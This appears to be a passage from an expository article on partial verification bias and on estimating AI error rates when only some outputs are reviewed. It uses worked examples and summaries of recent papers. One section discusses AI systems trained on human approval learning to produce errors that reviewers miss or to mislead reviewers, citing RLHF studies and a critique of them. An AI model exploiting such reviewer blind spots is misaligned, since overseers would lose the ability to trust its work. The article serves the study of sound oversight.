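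Rwebembera and colleagues used multiple imputation, with 70 imputed data sets, to predict disease from the screening result and each child's age, sex, weight and school class. Weighting would have been simpler because the researchers had set the odds of selection themselves. Imputation can use the extra information about each child, but it reintroduces a disease model that could be wrong.

Finally, a random draw only determines who is invited. If many of the selected women decline the examination, and those with symptoms are more willing to come, the verified women are no longer a random sample. Researchers then have to correct for the refusals with the same methods and assumptions that the random draw was supposed to make unnecessary.

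## How the medical problem maps onto verifying AI outputs

People who measure the reliability of AI outputs are in much the same position as the doctors. They can afford expert review for only some outputs and rarely pick those at random. The two problems correspond like this:

| In medicine | For AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Patient | Output, such as an answer, a program or a research summary |
| Disease | Error |
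| Index test | Automated judge or monitor |
| Positive index test | The judge flags the output as wrong |
| Biopsy | Full review by an expert |
| Age, symptoms and other recorded features | Topic, length, difficulty and other recorded features |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes.

The algebra of partial verification bias applies to AI outputs as it does to patients, because it concerns counts in a table. The medical evidence does not automatically apply, because it shows how doctors choose which patients to verify and how well corrections work in hospitals, and people may choose AI outputs quite differently. They may review the outputs a judge flags, much as doctors biopsy patients with a positive test, or they may review whatever is easy to check.

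### Reviewing what the judge flags

If only the judge's verdict affects which outputs people review, the formulas from the second section apply directly, and either the Begg–Greenes correction or weighting fixes the naive estimates. But if people review none of the outputs the judge passed, no formula can recover the judge's sensitivity.

This gap affects *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which evaluates a system that answers cardiology questions while an automated verifier flags false claims in the answers. Experts audited the flagged items and confirmed 59 as hallucinations, or claims the AI had made up. The study measures sensitivity as the share of those 59 that a given setup flags. But all 59 come from questions that the system had flagged at some point, so the denominator leaves out any error that every run accepted.

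The researchers therefore had experts also examine accepted claims. Claims that a second AI judge disputed were over-represented in that sample, so pooling the results without weighting would have overstated the share of missed errors about threefold. Uneven sampling does not bias the estimate if researchers know the sampling rates and weight by them.

The errors a judge misses can far outnumber its false alarms. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports audits of LinkedIn records that the AI model Qwen had labelled. In 650 audited records, reviewers found 73 cases Qwen had missed and 14 it had wrongly flagged. Across all the records, the estimated ratio of misses to false alarms was about 21 to 1. If the reviewers had read only flagged records, they would have found none of the misses.

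Sometimes the index test in a medical study is an AI system. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviews 13 studies of AI that reads mammograms. Only seven linked women with a negative screen to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening detected, so they could not count the ones it missed.

Reviewers can also select outputs unintentionally. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a person checked part of an AI judge's work, starting at the top of a list, and agreed with every verdict. But five of the sample's seven true positives were in the first 22 rows, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). The paper rightly says the perfect agreement comes from an unrepresentative part of the sample. Shuffling the list first would have avoided this problem.

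### Verifying what is easy

When people verify whatever is easy to check, difficulty affects which outputs get verified, just as chest pain affected which patients were verified in the second section. If difficulty is also related to error, the predictive values are no longer protected from bias.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs many quick and reliable judgements of success. Wei therefore expects AI to be much better at tasks that people can verify. If he is right, reviewers who check only the outputs that are easy to verify will mostly see the work that AI does best.

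The same selection affects benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks from the past ten years have objective answers that people can check quickly.

Outputs that are harder to check aren't always more likely to be wrong. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, one of Wei's examples, takes as much work as adding them, but a computer running ordinary arithmetic code rarely gets the sum wrong. Experiments that compare easy and hard outputs are needed to measure how much their error rates differ in practice.

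An invented example shows what such a gap would do. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs. Reviewers verify a random fifth of the easy ones but only a random fiftieth of the hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong | 350 (5%) | 1,200 (40%) | 1,550 (15.5%) |
| Verified | 1,400 | 60 | 1,460 |
| Wrong among the verified | 70 | 24 | 94 (6.4%) |

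The naive error rate is 6.4 percent, less than half the true rate of 15.5 percent. Counting each verified easy output as 5 and each verified hard one as 50 corrects the estimate, giving 70 × 5 + 24 × 50 = 1,550 errors.

Suppose an automated judge catches 90 percent of the errors in easy outputs and 25 percent of those in hard ones. It catches 315 + 300 = 615 of the 1,550 errors, so its true sensitivity is 40 percent. Among the verified outputs, it catches 63 + 6 = 69 of the 94 errors, so its naive sensitivity is 73 percent.

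The predictive values are wrong as well. If the judge also flags 10 percent of correct outputs, easy or hard, it passes 8,540 outputs, of which 935 are wrong. That is an error rate of 10.9 percent, compared with 2.0 percent among the passed outputs that were verified.

The simple Begg–Greenes correction barely helps here, because it uses only the judge's verdict. It gives an error rate of 6.6 percent and a sensitivity of 74 percent, almost the same as the naive figures. The version that also uses recorded features gives the right answer if difficulty is one of them. Arifin and Yusof apply this version to the heart data, with age as the feature.

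Even the right method leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 24 errors among 60 hard outputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate in hard outputs runs from about 28 to 53 percent. From that uncertainty alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 19 percent. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity depends on an even smaller number, the six hard errors it caught. If it had caught three, the estimated sensitivity would be 30 percent instead of 40.

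### The direction of the error

In the example, people underestimate how common errors are. But selective verification in medicine usually makes disease look more common than it is, because doctors choose to verify the patients who seem ill, as they did in the thallium study.

Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, found the same tendency in 49 studies of thyroid lumps that a needle test could not classify. Only patients who had surgery received a definitive diagnosis, and the lumps surgeons left in place were presumably mostly benign, so they conclude that the studies overestimate how many lumps are malignant. Cortes and colleagues put the usual risk at 20 to 30 percent, but the averages in their four groups of studies ranged from 33 to 85 percent.

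People who review AI outputs can also introduce partial verification bias if they mainly check outputs that look wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looks for wrong answer keys in cybersecurity benchmarks. It flags a question when at least half of the AI models choose the same answer and it differs from the key. An AI verifier then searches trusted sources to see which answer is right, and human annotators confirmed 46 of 50 of its decisions. Wrong keys are surely more common among the flagged questions than among the rest, and the paper sensibly does not apply the flagged questions' error rate to whole benchmarks.

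A reported error rate is hard to interpret without knowing why people verified the outputs they did. The rate is probably too high if they chose suspicious outputs and too low if they chose easy ones. People who wanted to show that a system is safe would have little reason to object to a rate that is too low.

### When nobody verifies the hard outputs

Suppose the reviewers in the example skip the hard outputs. They find 70 errors among 1,400 easy outputs and report an error rate of 5 percent. The data are consistent with any error rate among the 3,000 hard outputs. If the easy outputs contain 350 errors, the total is between 350 and 3,350, so the overall error rate is between 3.5 and 33.5 percent.

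The bounds on the judge's sensitivity are even wider. Reviewers would see the judge catch 63 of 70 errors, or 90 percent. But it passed 2,520 hard outputs and flagged 480. If all those it passed were wrong and all those it flagged were correct, its sensitivity would be 11 percent. In the opposite case, it would be 96 percent.

Weighting cannot narrow these ranges because none of the verified outputs are hard. This is the overlap problem, which is easy to miss here because the review looks thorough. Checking all 7,000 easy outputs would remove the uncertainty about them, but the bounds would still be 30 percentage points apart.

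### Where the analogy strains

The calculations assume that someone has labelled each output as easy or hard. If reviewers skip confusing outputs without labelling them as hard, the judge's verdict is the only recorded feature, and the correction fails, as shown above.

Labeling tasks only as easy or hard may also be too crude. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares this split to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Fact-checking a long essay is tedious but possible, whereas finding out whether an unusual diet is healthy, another of Wei's examples, takes years. If reviewers pick the outputs that are easiest to check within the hard group, the data are missing not at random.

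Zhou's ratios from the fourth section show how much this matters. Suppose reviewers are half as likely to verify a wrong hard output as a correct one. The 24 wrong and 36 correct hard outputs they checked would then imply an error rate of 24 ÷ (24 + ½ × 36), or 57 percent, among all hard outputs. The overall error rate would be 20.6 percent instead of 15.5 percent.

No reviewer can check some AI outputs, just as doctors have no lesion to biopsy when a breast scan is clear. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend follow-up in such cases, and this also works for some AI outputs. If nobody can tell whether a program is reliable by reading it, its users may find out by using it. Follow-up works badly if the first clear sign of an error would be a disaster.

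Another substitute is to have a second AI model check the first. Mochen Yang, in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), calls this circular when checking is almost as hard as solving. To verify a translation properly, for instance, a person would have to translate the passage again. If a second model can do that reliably, it's unclear why the first is needed. Disagreement between two models can still point to errors, since they may make different mistakes, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may be wrong in the same way.

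*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related limit on estimating calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Any estimate that uses no true labels, including one from an AI judge, has a worst-case error of at least one half. The error may be much smaller in a typical case, but nobody can know that without checking some answers against the truth.

### Errors that adapt to the reviewer

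The most serious difference from medicine may be that developers train AI systems on people's judgements. Training that rewards a system when reviewers approve of its work tends to remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss, whereas tumours don't become harder to see because radiologists missed similar ones in the past.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies this argument to AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Its main concern is tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one. AI agents trained on human approval could produce convincing research with serious errors, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

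They add that AI agents can make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not check the file name.

In the example, expert review becomes an imperfect reference standard if experts recognise every error in the easy outputs but only half of those in the hard ones. They would then find 12 errors among the 60 hard outputs instead of 24, and weighting would give an overall error rate of 9.5 percent instead of 15.5 percent. If the judge catches only errors that the experts also recognise, its sensitivity would appear to be 65 percent instead of 40 percent. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them.

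This part of the argument rests more on theory than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained on human ratings. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long stories and by 18.3 percent on programming problems.

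However, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious flaws in the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training code cut the stories so short that at least 86 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The AI model that scored the answers during training did not receive the stories, so it could reward only what sounded persuasive.

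They fixed these problems and repeated the training in one setting with a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

Medicine offers one close parallel, in infectious disease. Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria in Africa detect a protein called HRP2. Some parasites lack the gene for it, so an infected person can test negative, go without treatment and pass the parasites on. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* estimates, from a survey of 12,572 people, that these tests would miss 9.7 percent of cases for this reason. It proposes that treating only people who test positive helped parasites without the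 gene to spread.

*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* supports this explanation. It adds that a related protein, HRP3, can still trigger a positive result, so parasites escape detection more reliably when they lack both proteins. Researchers could measure the gap because they also used laboratory methods that don't depend on HRP2. Reviewers of AI outputs would similarly need a check that had no part in training and could detect errors that the usual reviewers miss.

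### Random sampling and easier checks

In other ways, AI outputs are much easier to study than patients. Examining an output doesn't require an invasive procedure. A company can keep every output its system produces and have reviewers check any sample it likes, including a random one, without losing cases as medical studies do when patients refuse a test or miss an appointment. A stored output also doesn't change, so several experts can examine the same one years later, whereas a patient's condition may have improved or worsened by then.

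Random selection also makes the result less dependent on the AI judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests an estimator that combines AI judges with randomised human audits. The researchers deliberately distorted the judges, in one case making all of them fail together on about 8 percent of the items. The estimates remained valid because they rely on the random audits, and the judges' quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

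Checking a random sample largely addresses the worry about hidden difficulty, because the draw doesn't depend on whether an output looks hard. But this only works if reviewers finish checking the hard outputs they draw. If they replace a confusing one with the next on the list, the sample is no longer random.

Re-verifying AI outputs is easy only in comparison with surgery. MIT Sloan describes a model by the economist Christian Catalini in which the cost of automation keeps falling while human verification stays limited by biology and time, so AI agents carry out tasks faster than people can audit them.

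Suppose that in the example, an easy review takes five minutes and a hard one takes two hours. The 60 hard reviews would take 120 hours, slightly more than the 1,400 easy ones. Cutting the easy reviews to 500 would free enough time to increase the hard ones from 60 to about 97. This would modestly reduce the standard error of the overall error rate, from 1.9 to 1.6 percentage points, without adding review time.

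Rare errors cause more trouble, as they did in medicine. In one simulation in *Who Is the Regression About?*, the AI missed 10 percent of the cases it should have flagged, and an audit of 1,500 records found only 16 of those misses. According to *The Verification Tax*, halving the worst-case calibration error takes about four times as many labels when auditors choose which inputs to test, compared with eight times when they accept whatever labels are available. Choosing helps only if they pick inputs for what the answers will reveal about the model, rather than for how quickly they can check them.

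A sample may give a good estimate of an error rate but little information about any single output. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who checks a random subset of a document's claims. Suppose an unreliable report contains 200 claims, 4 of them false, and the reviewer checks 20. The reviewer has about a 65 percent chance of finding none of the false ones. If half of all reports are unreliable in this way and the rest have no false claims, finding no false claims raises the chance that a report is reliable from 50 to only about 60 percent.

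Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten share a mistaken assumption, they can all be misleading. Developers draw a single conclusion from the papers, so there is no larger group of similar conclusions to sample from.

Wei instead suggests making the task itself easier to verify. Checking the solution to a competition maths problem takes seconds with an answer key. Reading someone's code is tedious, but a good set of test cases can quickly show whether it works. People do the hard work of writing the answer key or tests once, before the AI produces anything, and can then check any number of outputs.

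This could help most where nobody verifies the hard outputs. Suppose new test cases make 2,000 of the 3,000 hard outputs checkable, and 40 percent of those are wrong. Known errors then rise from 350 to 1,150, and the bounds on the overall error rate narrow from 3.5–33.5 percent to 11.5–21.5 percent.

Test cases are a weaker reference standard than full review because a program can pass every test and still fail on something the tests don't cover. Wei himself asks for "ample coverage". Evaluators who use test cases for some outputs and expert review for others also introduce differential verification, so they should report the two sets of results separately.

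It is less clear how to write an answer key for a judgement about whether a future AI system will be safe. One proposal is to break such a task into smaller ones that are easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help, but some of the smaller tasks will still need difficult judgements, and people must then combine answers whose errors may be related. They suggest testing review methods on problems that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't, or on finished research whose results the AI hasn't seen. Researchers would then know the truth about every output, as they do in a simulation, and could measure which errors reviewers miss.

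## Estimating AI accuracy from partly verified outputs

When an automated judge labels every output and reviewers verify only a few, the judge's labels give a precise but biased error rate. The reviewers' labels give an unbiased but less precise rate, provided the reviewers chose those outputs at random. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines both sets of labels.

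### Subtracting the judge's average error

Take the 10,000 outputs from the previous section, of which 1,550 are wrong. The judge flags 615 of the wrong outputs and 845 of the correct ones, or 1,460 in total, so its labels alone suggest an error rate of 14.6 percent. Prediction-powered inference corrects that figure with the verified outputs:

estimated error rate = share of all outputs flagged − (share of verified outputs flagged − share of verified outputs that are wrong)

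Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen outputs. The judge flagged 80 of them (16.0 percent), and the reviewers find that 84 are wrong (16.8 percent). The judge's rate is 0.8 points too low in this sample, so we add 0.8 points to its rate for all outputs, 14.6 percent, and estimate that 15.4 percent are wrong. The reviewers' labels alone would give 16.8 percent. The formula gives a lower estimate because the judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of all the outputs, which suggests that the sample contains more errors than usual.

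The formula is a special case of the doubly robust estimator from the third section, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also notes. Here the judge's label replaces the disease model's prediction, and every output has the same 500 in 10,000 chance of being verified, so each correction counts 20 times. The reviewers found four more errors than the judge flagged in the 500 outputs they checked, so the estimate is 1,460 + 4 × 20 = 1,540 errors, or 15.4 percent. When reviewers sample at random, the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

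A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's labels by a factor chosen to minimise the variance, and ignores the judge if that factor is zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare both versions with the older Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It takes the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the verified outputs:

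estimated error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimator is less precise than prediction-powered inference. For 500 random reviews in the example, the variance formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels only | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.9 |
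| Tuned version | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 |

This judge is nearly useless for this purpose because it misses 60 percent of the errors. If it caught 90 percent and flagged only 2 percent of correct outputs, ordinary prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of 0.9 points.

Chen and colleagues also show that for a yes-or-no judge, the tuned version is as precise in large samples as any method can be. The optimal calculation multiplies the error rate among flagged outputs by the share of outputs flagged, does the same for passed outputs, and adds the two. The sum is the denominator of the 1983 Begg–Greenes formula for sensitivity.

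### When the verified outputs are not a random sample

Standard prediction-powered inference requires the human labels to be missing completely at random. Chen and colleagues state this requirement for their set-up, in which chance alone decides which outputs people label, regardless of how the judge or a person would rate them. The malaria samples lost by accident were missing in the same way.

The method can fail badly if reviewers instead use the judge's verdict to choose which outputs to check. Suppose they check all 1,460 flagged outputs and a random tenth of the 8,540 that the judge passed. The judge flagged 63.1 percent of these verified outputs, but only 30.6 percent are wrong, so its flag rate appears 32.5 points too high. Subtracting 32.5 points from its overall flag rate of 14.6 percent gives an estimated error rate of −17.9 percent. Applied to the same reviews, the Begg–Greenes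 method gives the correct rate of 15.5 percent.

An analyst can see that a negative error rate is wrong, but the estimate can look plausible when reviewers favour easy outputs. In the previous section's example, they checked 1,400 easy outputs and 60 hard ones. The judge flagged about 14.1 percent of the checked outputs, and 6.4 percent are wrong. Prediction-powered inference gives an error rate of 7.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5.2 to 8.8 percent, far below the true 15.5 percent. The correction barely helps because it is based mainly on easy outputs, where the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms, whereas on hard outputs they are mostly missed errors.

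### When the truth affects verification

Song and colleagues tested what happens when labelling depends on the outcome. They used satellite-based predictions of house prices and made homes in the top fifth by price ten times as likely as the others to be labelled with a recorded price. They then estimated how prices relate to income, night-time lights and road length with six methods: an analysis of the labelled homes only, prediction-powered inference, its tuned version, two versions that train the prediction model on the labelled homes, and one that corrects the regression coefficients directly.

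All six gave biased results, and the analysis of labelled homes often did no better than the others. A later version of the paper adds tests in which expensive homes were labelled two or five times as often. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

Song and colleagues show the bias in graphs, and a simpler example shows how large it can be. Suppose a fifth of an AI system's outputs are wrong and reviewers are ten times as likely to check a wrong output as a correct one. About 71 percent of the verified outputs would then be wrong. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, prediction-powered inference estimates an error rate of 41 percent. If they are both 95 percent, it estimates 25 percent, still above the true 20 percent.

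The general rule is short. If only the truth affects verification,

remaining bias = naive bias × (share of errors the judge misses + share of correct outputs it flags)

With the first judge, the naive bias of 51 points shrinks to 51 × 0.4, or about 21 points.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was very imprecise above, would give the right answer here because selection by the truth alone leaves the judge's sensitivity and specificity unbiased. Selection by the test result similarly leaves predictive values unbiased. But the estimator fails when reviewers favour easy outputs. In that example, the judge's sensitivity is 73 percent on the verified outputs but 40 percent overall, so the estimator gives an incorrect error rate of 7.3 percent.

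Song and colleagues describe another problem, which they call double-dipping, that can arise even with a random sample. They trained a prediction model on the same labelled homes they later used to correct it. With 1,000 labelled homes for training and 1,000 for the analysis, the 90 percent confidence intervals for most coefficients contained the true value only about half the time. When they trained the model on separate homes, the intervals contained the true value close to 90 percent of the time. The same problem could occur if a company adjusts its judge until it matches the reviewers' verdicts on a set of outputs, then uses that set to measure the judge's errors. Song and colleagues warn that outsiders can't rule out such overlap when a language model's training data are secret.

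### Correcting for recorded features

If the records show which outputs are easy and which are hard, each correction can have its own weight. In the example, the judge flags 126 more easy outputs than the reviewers find wrong, and each counts 5 times. On the hard outputs, the reviewers find on average 14.4 more errors than the judge flags, and each counts 50 times. The judge's total of 1,460 is therefore too low by 720 − 630 = 90 errors, and adding these gives the true number, 1,550.

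Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, extend this idea to human ratings, such as how helpful or harmful a chatbot's answer is. They address two kinds of selection at once. The raters and conversations in a study may differ from those in actual use, and some raters skip items or fail attention checks. Their judge is a language model told to answer as a "persona", a person of a given age, sex or background.

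The method needs one model to predict human ratings from the persona's rating and other recorded features, and another to estimate the weights. Each weight is the ratio of how common that kind of rater and conversation is in actual use to how common it is in the rating study, divided by the chance that the rater completed the item. The estimate is valid if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough as the data grow, so a more accurate model can compensate for a less accurate one. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same kind of conversation alike in both settings, and that every kind of item has some chance of being rated.

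Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on two collections of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. The table shows how often 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average, over all the conditions they tried:

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| A more flexible version (RePPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
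| Doubly robust, with the two parts of the weight estimated separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, with the whole weight estimated at once | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The doubly robust method handles this kind of selection better, but how the weights are estimated matters almost as much. Dividing one uncertain probability by another can produce huge weights, and estimating their ratio directly avoids this. Ordinary weighting without a prediction model missed the true average on PRISM by 25 points on a 100-point scale.

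The tests are only partly realistic. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5. DICES has real human ratings, but even the best method fell short of 95 percent on it. The researchers also controlled how the samples differed and who dropped out, so the experiment can't show whether recorded features explain why real raters skip items.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study a similar problem with hospital records. They estimate how often a prediction model will be wrong in a new hospital when the only available diagnoses come from the original hospital, where doctors tested only some patients. The equivalent for an AI judge would be its error rate on new outputs. Their estimator is valid if the original hospital's outcomes are missing at random and meet the overlap condition. It also requires that patients with the same recorded features have the same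 risk in both hospitals, and that no kind of patient is vastly more common in the new hospital than in the original one.

One study used real patient records but simulated the outcomes, so that the true error rate was known. Older patients had a higher simulated risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome. The study's estimator had the least bias across three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the first hospital. Methods that corrected only for the difference between hospitals, or only for selective testing, were biased.

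Ulichney and Coston then tested the estimators with one assumption violated at a time. When an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether the researchers could see it, every estimator became more biased as that factor's effect grew. Their own estimator was one of the two best under mild and moderate violations, but it had no special protection against such factors.

AI outputs have one advantage here that neither paper relies on. When a reviewer skips a confusing proof, the proof is still on file, whereas a doctor's hunch about a patient may never be written down. In principle, everything about the output that influenced the reviewer's decision is recorded, although the reviewer's expertise and mood may not be.

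In practice, a statistical model works from a summary of the text. Guerdan and colleagues reduced each conversation to 15 numbers, and such a summary could easily leave out whatever makes a proof confusing. But if a more detailed summary identifies exactly the outputs that reviewers always skip, no verified outputs resemble them, and the overlap condition fails.

### Choosing which outputs to review

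Reviewers don't need to model their own choices if a computer selects outputs for review at random with known probabilities. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference*, whose tests with faulty judges appeared in the previous section, describes a method that sets an audit probability for each new output from its recorded features, the judges' scores and the results of earlier audits. This probability never falls below a fixed minimum, so no kind of output is excluded from review. A random draw then determines whether a person reviews the output.

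The method also lets people check results as they come in and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when used this way, because each check is another chance to stop at a misleading moment. The method's intervals are wider to allow for this.

The best audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the human label among outputs with the same recorded information. In the example, 5 percent of the easy outputs and 40 percent of the hard ones are wrong, so the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.49. If difficulty were the only recorded feature, a hard output should be about 2.25 times as likely to be audited as an easy one.

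In one test on real data, the researchers measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots' answers. The true rate was about 62 percent. The method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100.

The method seems to need fewer labels mainly because of how it combines them. In a simulation, its choice of which outputs to audit reduced the number of labels needed by about 10 percent compared with auditing every output at the same rate. When all methods audited at the same rate, its way of calculating the estimate needed 36 percent fewer labels than prediction-powered inference, although its interval was slightly wider.

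Auditing outputs more often when the AI judges had low confidence worked about as well as auditing all outputs at the same rate, and auditing more often when the judges disagreed was clearly worse. Judges can have high confidence about outputs on which the human verdict is hard to predict, and they can disagree for reasons unrelated to that verdict.

The method counts labels but ignores how long each one takes. The standard rule in survey sampling also divides the audit probability by the square root of the review time. If a hard review takes two hours and an easy one five minutes, a hard output should have slightly less than half the audit probability of an easy one. Reviewers therefore have a reason to check easy outputs more often, but in the example they checked hard outputs only a tenth as often.

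### Finding the errors that the judge passed

Errors that the judge passes are false negatives, and a random sample of outputs contains few of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* shows this with a language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. According to the employers' own entries, the model wrongly labelled about 300 postings as remote and missed about 2,600 remote ones, or 55 percent of all remote jobs.

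On these figures, a random sample of 250 postings would contain about 18 misses. An analyst who found exactly 18 could conclude only that the model had missed between about 1,600 and 4,000 postings. As with the biopsies in Cronin and Vickers's simulations, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of misses found.

Which remote postings the model missed also matters. They were about twice as long as the ones it caught and, within groups of similar jobs, paid about 8 percent more. The model tended to overlook a mention of remote work in the middle or at the end of a long posting, and long postings were often for better-paid jobs. With the model's labels, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40 percent too small. Choosing the misses at random, while keeping the same number in each group, removed about two-thirds of that bias. Eighteen misses are far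 too few to reveal such a pattern reliably.

According to the paper, a simple random sample contains "almost no misses". That is an exaggeration for these data, but it becomes true as errors get rarer. Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and a judge flags 900 of the errors and 2 percent of the correct outputs. That leaves 100 errors among about 979,000 passed outputs. If reviewers check 2,000 of these at random, they have about an 82 percent chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is still nearly 1,500 missed errors, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 38 percent, although it is really 90 percent.

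This calculation assumes that nothing on record indicates where the misses are. In the LinkedIn data, the researchers could predict much of this from industry, experience level and type of work. In the group of jobs where remote work was most common, 26 percent of the postings that the model left unflagged were remote, compared with 1.2 percent in the group where it was rarest. Checking 250 unflagged postings would find about 65 misses in the first group and 3 in the second. The researchers therefore recommend sampling every group but checking the most postings where misses are likely. Their estimates are still uncertain, because one posting from a large unflagged group can represent 300 others.

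The limits in *The Verification Tax* apply to worst-case calibration error and don't determine how many reviews it takes to estimate a single error rate. Quadrupling the number of random reviews halves that estimate's standard error, whatever the judge's quality.

Both kinds of calculation also assume that reviewers label correctly. The LinkedIn study found signs that other information a reader can see affects the label. One reader's decisions about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, a difference the paper calls suggestive. For the same reason, it would be sensible to hide the judge's verdict from reviewers.

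### When people verify only good outputs

Sometimes people confirm the outputs they like and leave the rest unlabelled. The verified set then contains no errors, and Zhou's correction from the fourth section becomes zero divided by zero. For example, 2,000 confirmations among 10,000 outputs could mean that 8,000 outputs are good, if people confirm one in four good outputs, or that 6,000 are, if they confirm one in three.

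Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a way around this for judges that choose the better of two answers. A verified positive is a comparison for which a person's choice is known, and the unlabelled comparisons have only the judge's choice. The method has three steps:

1. A pretrained model turns each answer into a list of numbers. Subtracting the losing answer's numbers from the winning answer's gives a direction, which represents how the winner is better.
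2. A matching procedure pairs a fixed share of the unlabelled comparisons with verified ones that have similar directions.
3. The method reverses the judge's choice in the comparisons that match poorly.

Zhang and colleagues report that the procedure brought the judge's choices closer to human preferences on several benchmarks. They also prove that, with enough verified positives, it matches only comparisons in which the judge chose correctly. The proof assumes that the verified positives are drawn from the same distribution as all the good comparisons. But they write in the introduction that reviewers tend to pick fluent or high-impact outputs and skip weak or ambiguous ones. If so, a correct choice between two difficult proofs may look nothing like the verified examples, and the procedure could reverse it.

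The proof also assumes that the directions of good choices lie close together and those of bad choices lie elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues justify this partly by a filtering step that removes verified examples with unusual directions. But filtering the verified examples doesn't make the good choices among the unlabelled comparisons any less varied.

Even if every assumption holds, the share matched has to be close to the share of choices the judge got right, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the judge is right in 85 percent of comparisons, and the procedure matches 60 percent, all of them correct. The method then reverses the other 40 percent, which corrects 15 percent of all choices but makes 25 percent wrong, so the judge's accuracy falls from 85 to 75 percent. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that the matched choices are correct.

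Reviewers could catch such a failure by checking a random sample of 100 reversed choices. In this example, they would find that about 62 had been right before the method reversed them.

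## Experiments comparing easily verified and hard AI outputs

The corrections in the previous section treat verified outputs as representative of unverified ones. If people verify only easy outputs, this works only if the hard ones are wrong about as often. Testing that takes a lot of work because someone has to verify the hard outputs too, so much of the evidence is indirect. Some studies compare easy and hard questions that all have known answers. Others apply a simple check and a more thorough one to the same outputs.

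### Training on easy problems

Two studies from 2024 suggested that easy material might be enough to prepare AI for hard tasks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave language models either easy or hard examples and then tested them only on hard questions. With the examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b did about equally well either way. Easy examples seemed to help less on the hard questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but they worked just as well as hard ones when the test covered all levels. Hase and colleagues think the model had already learned most of what it needed, and a few easy examples were enough for it to use that knowledge.

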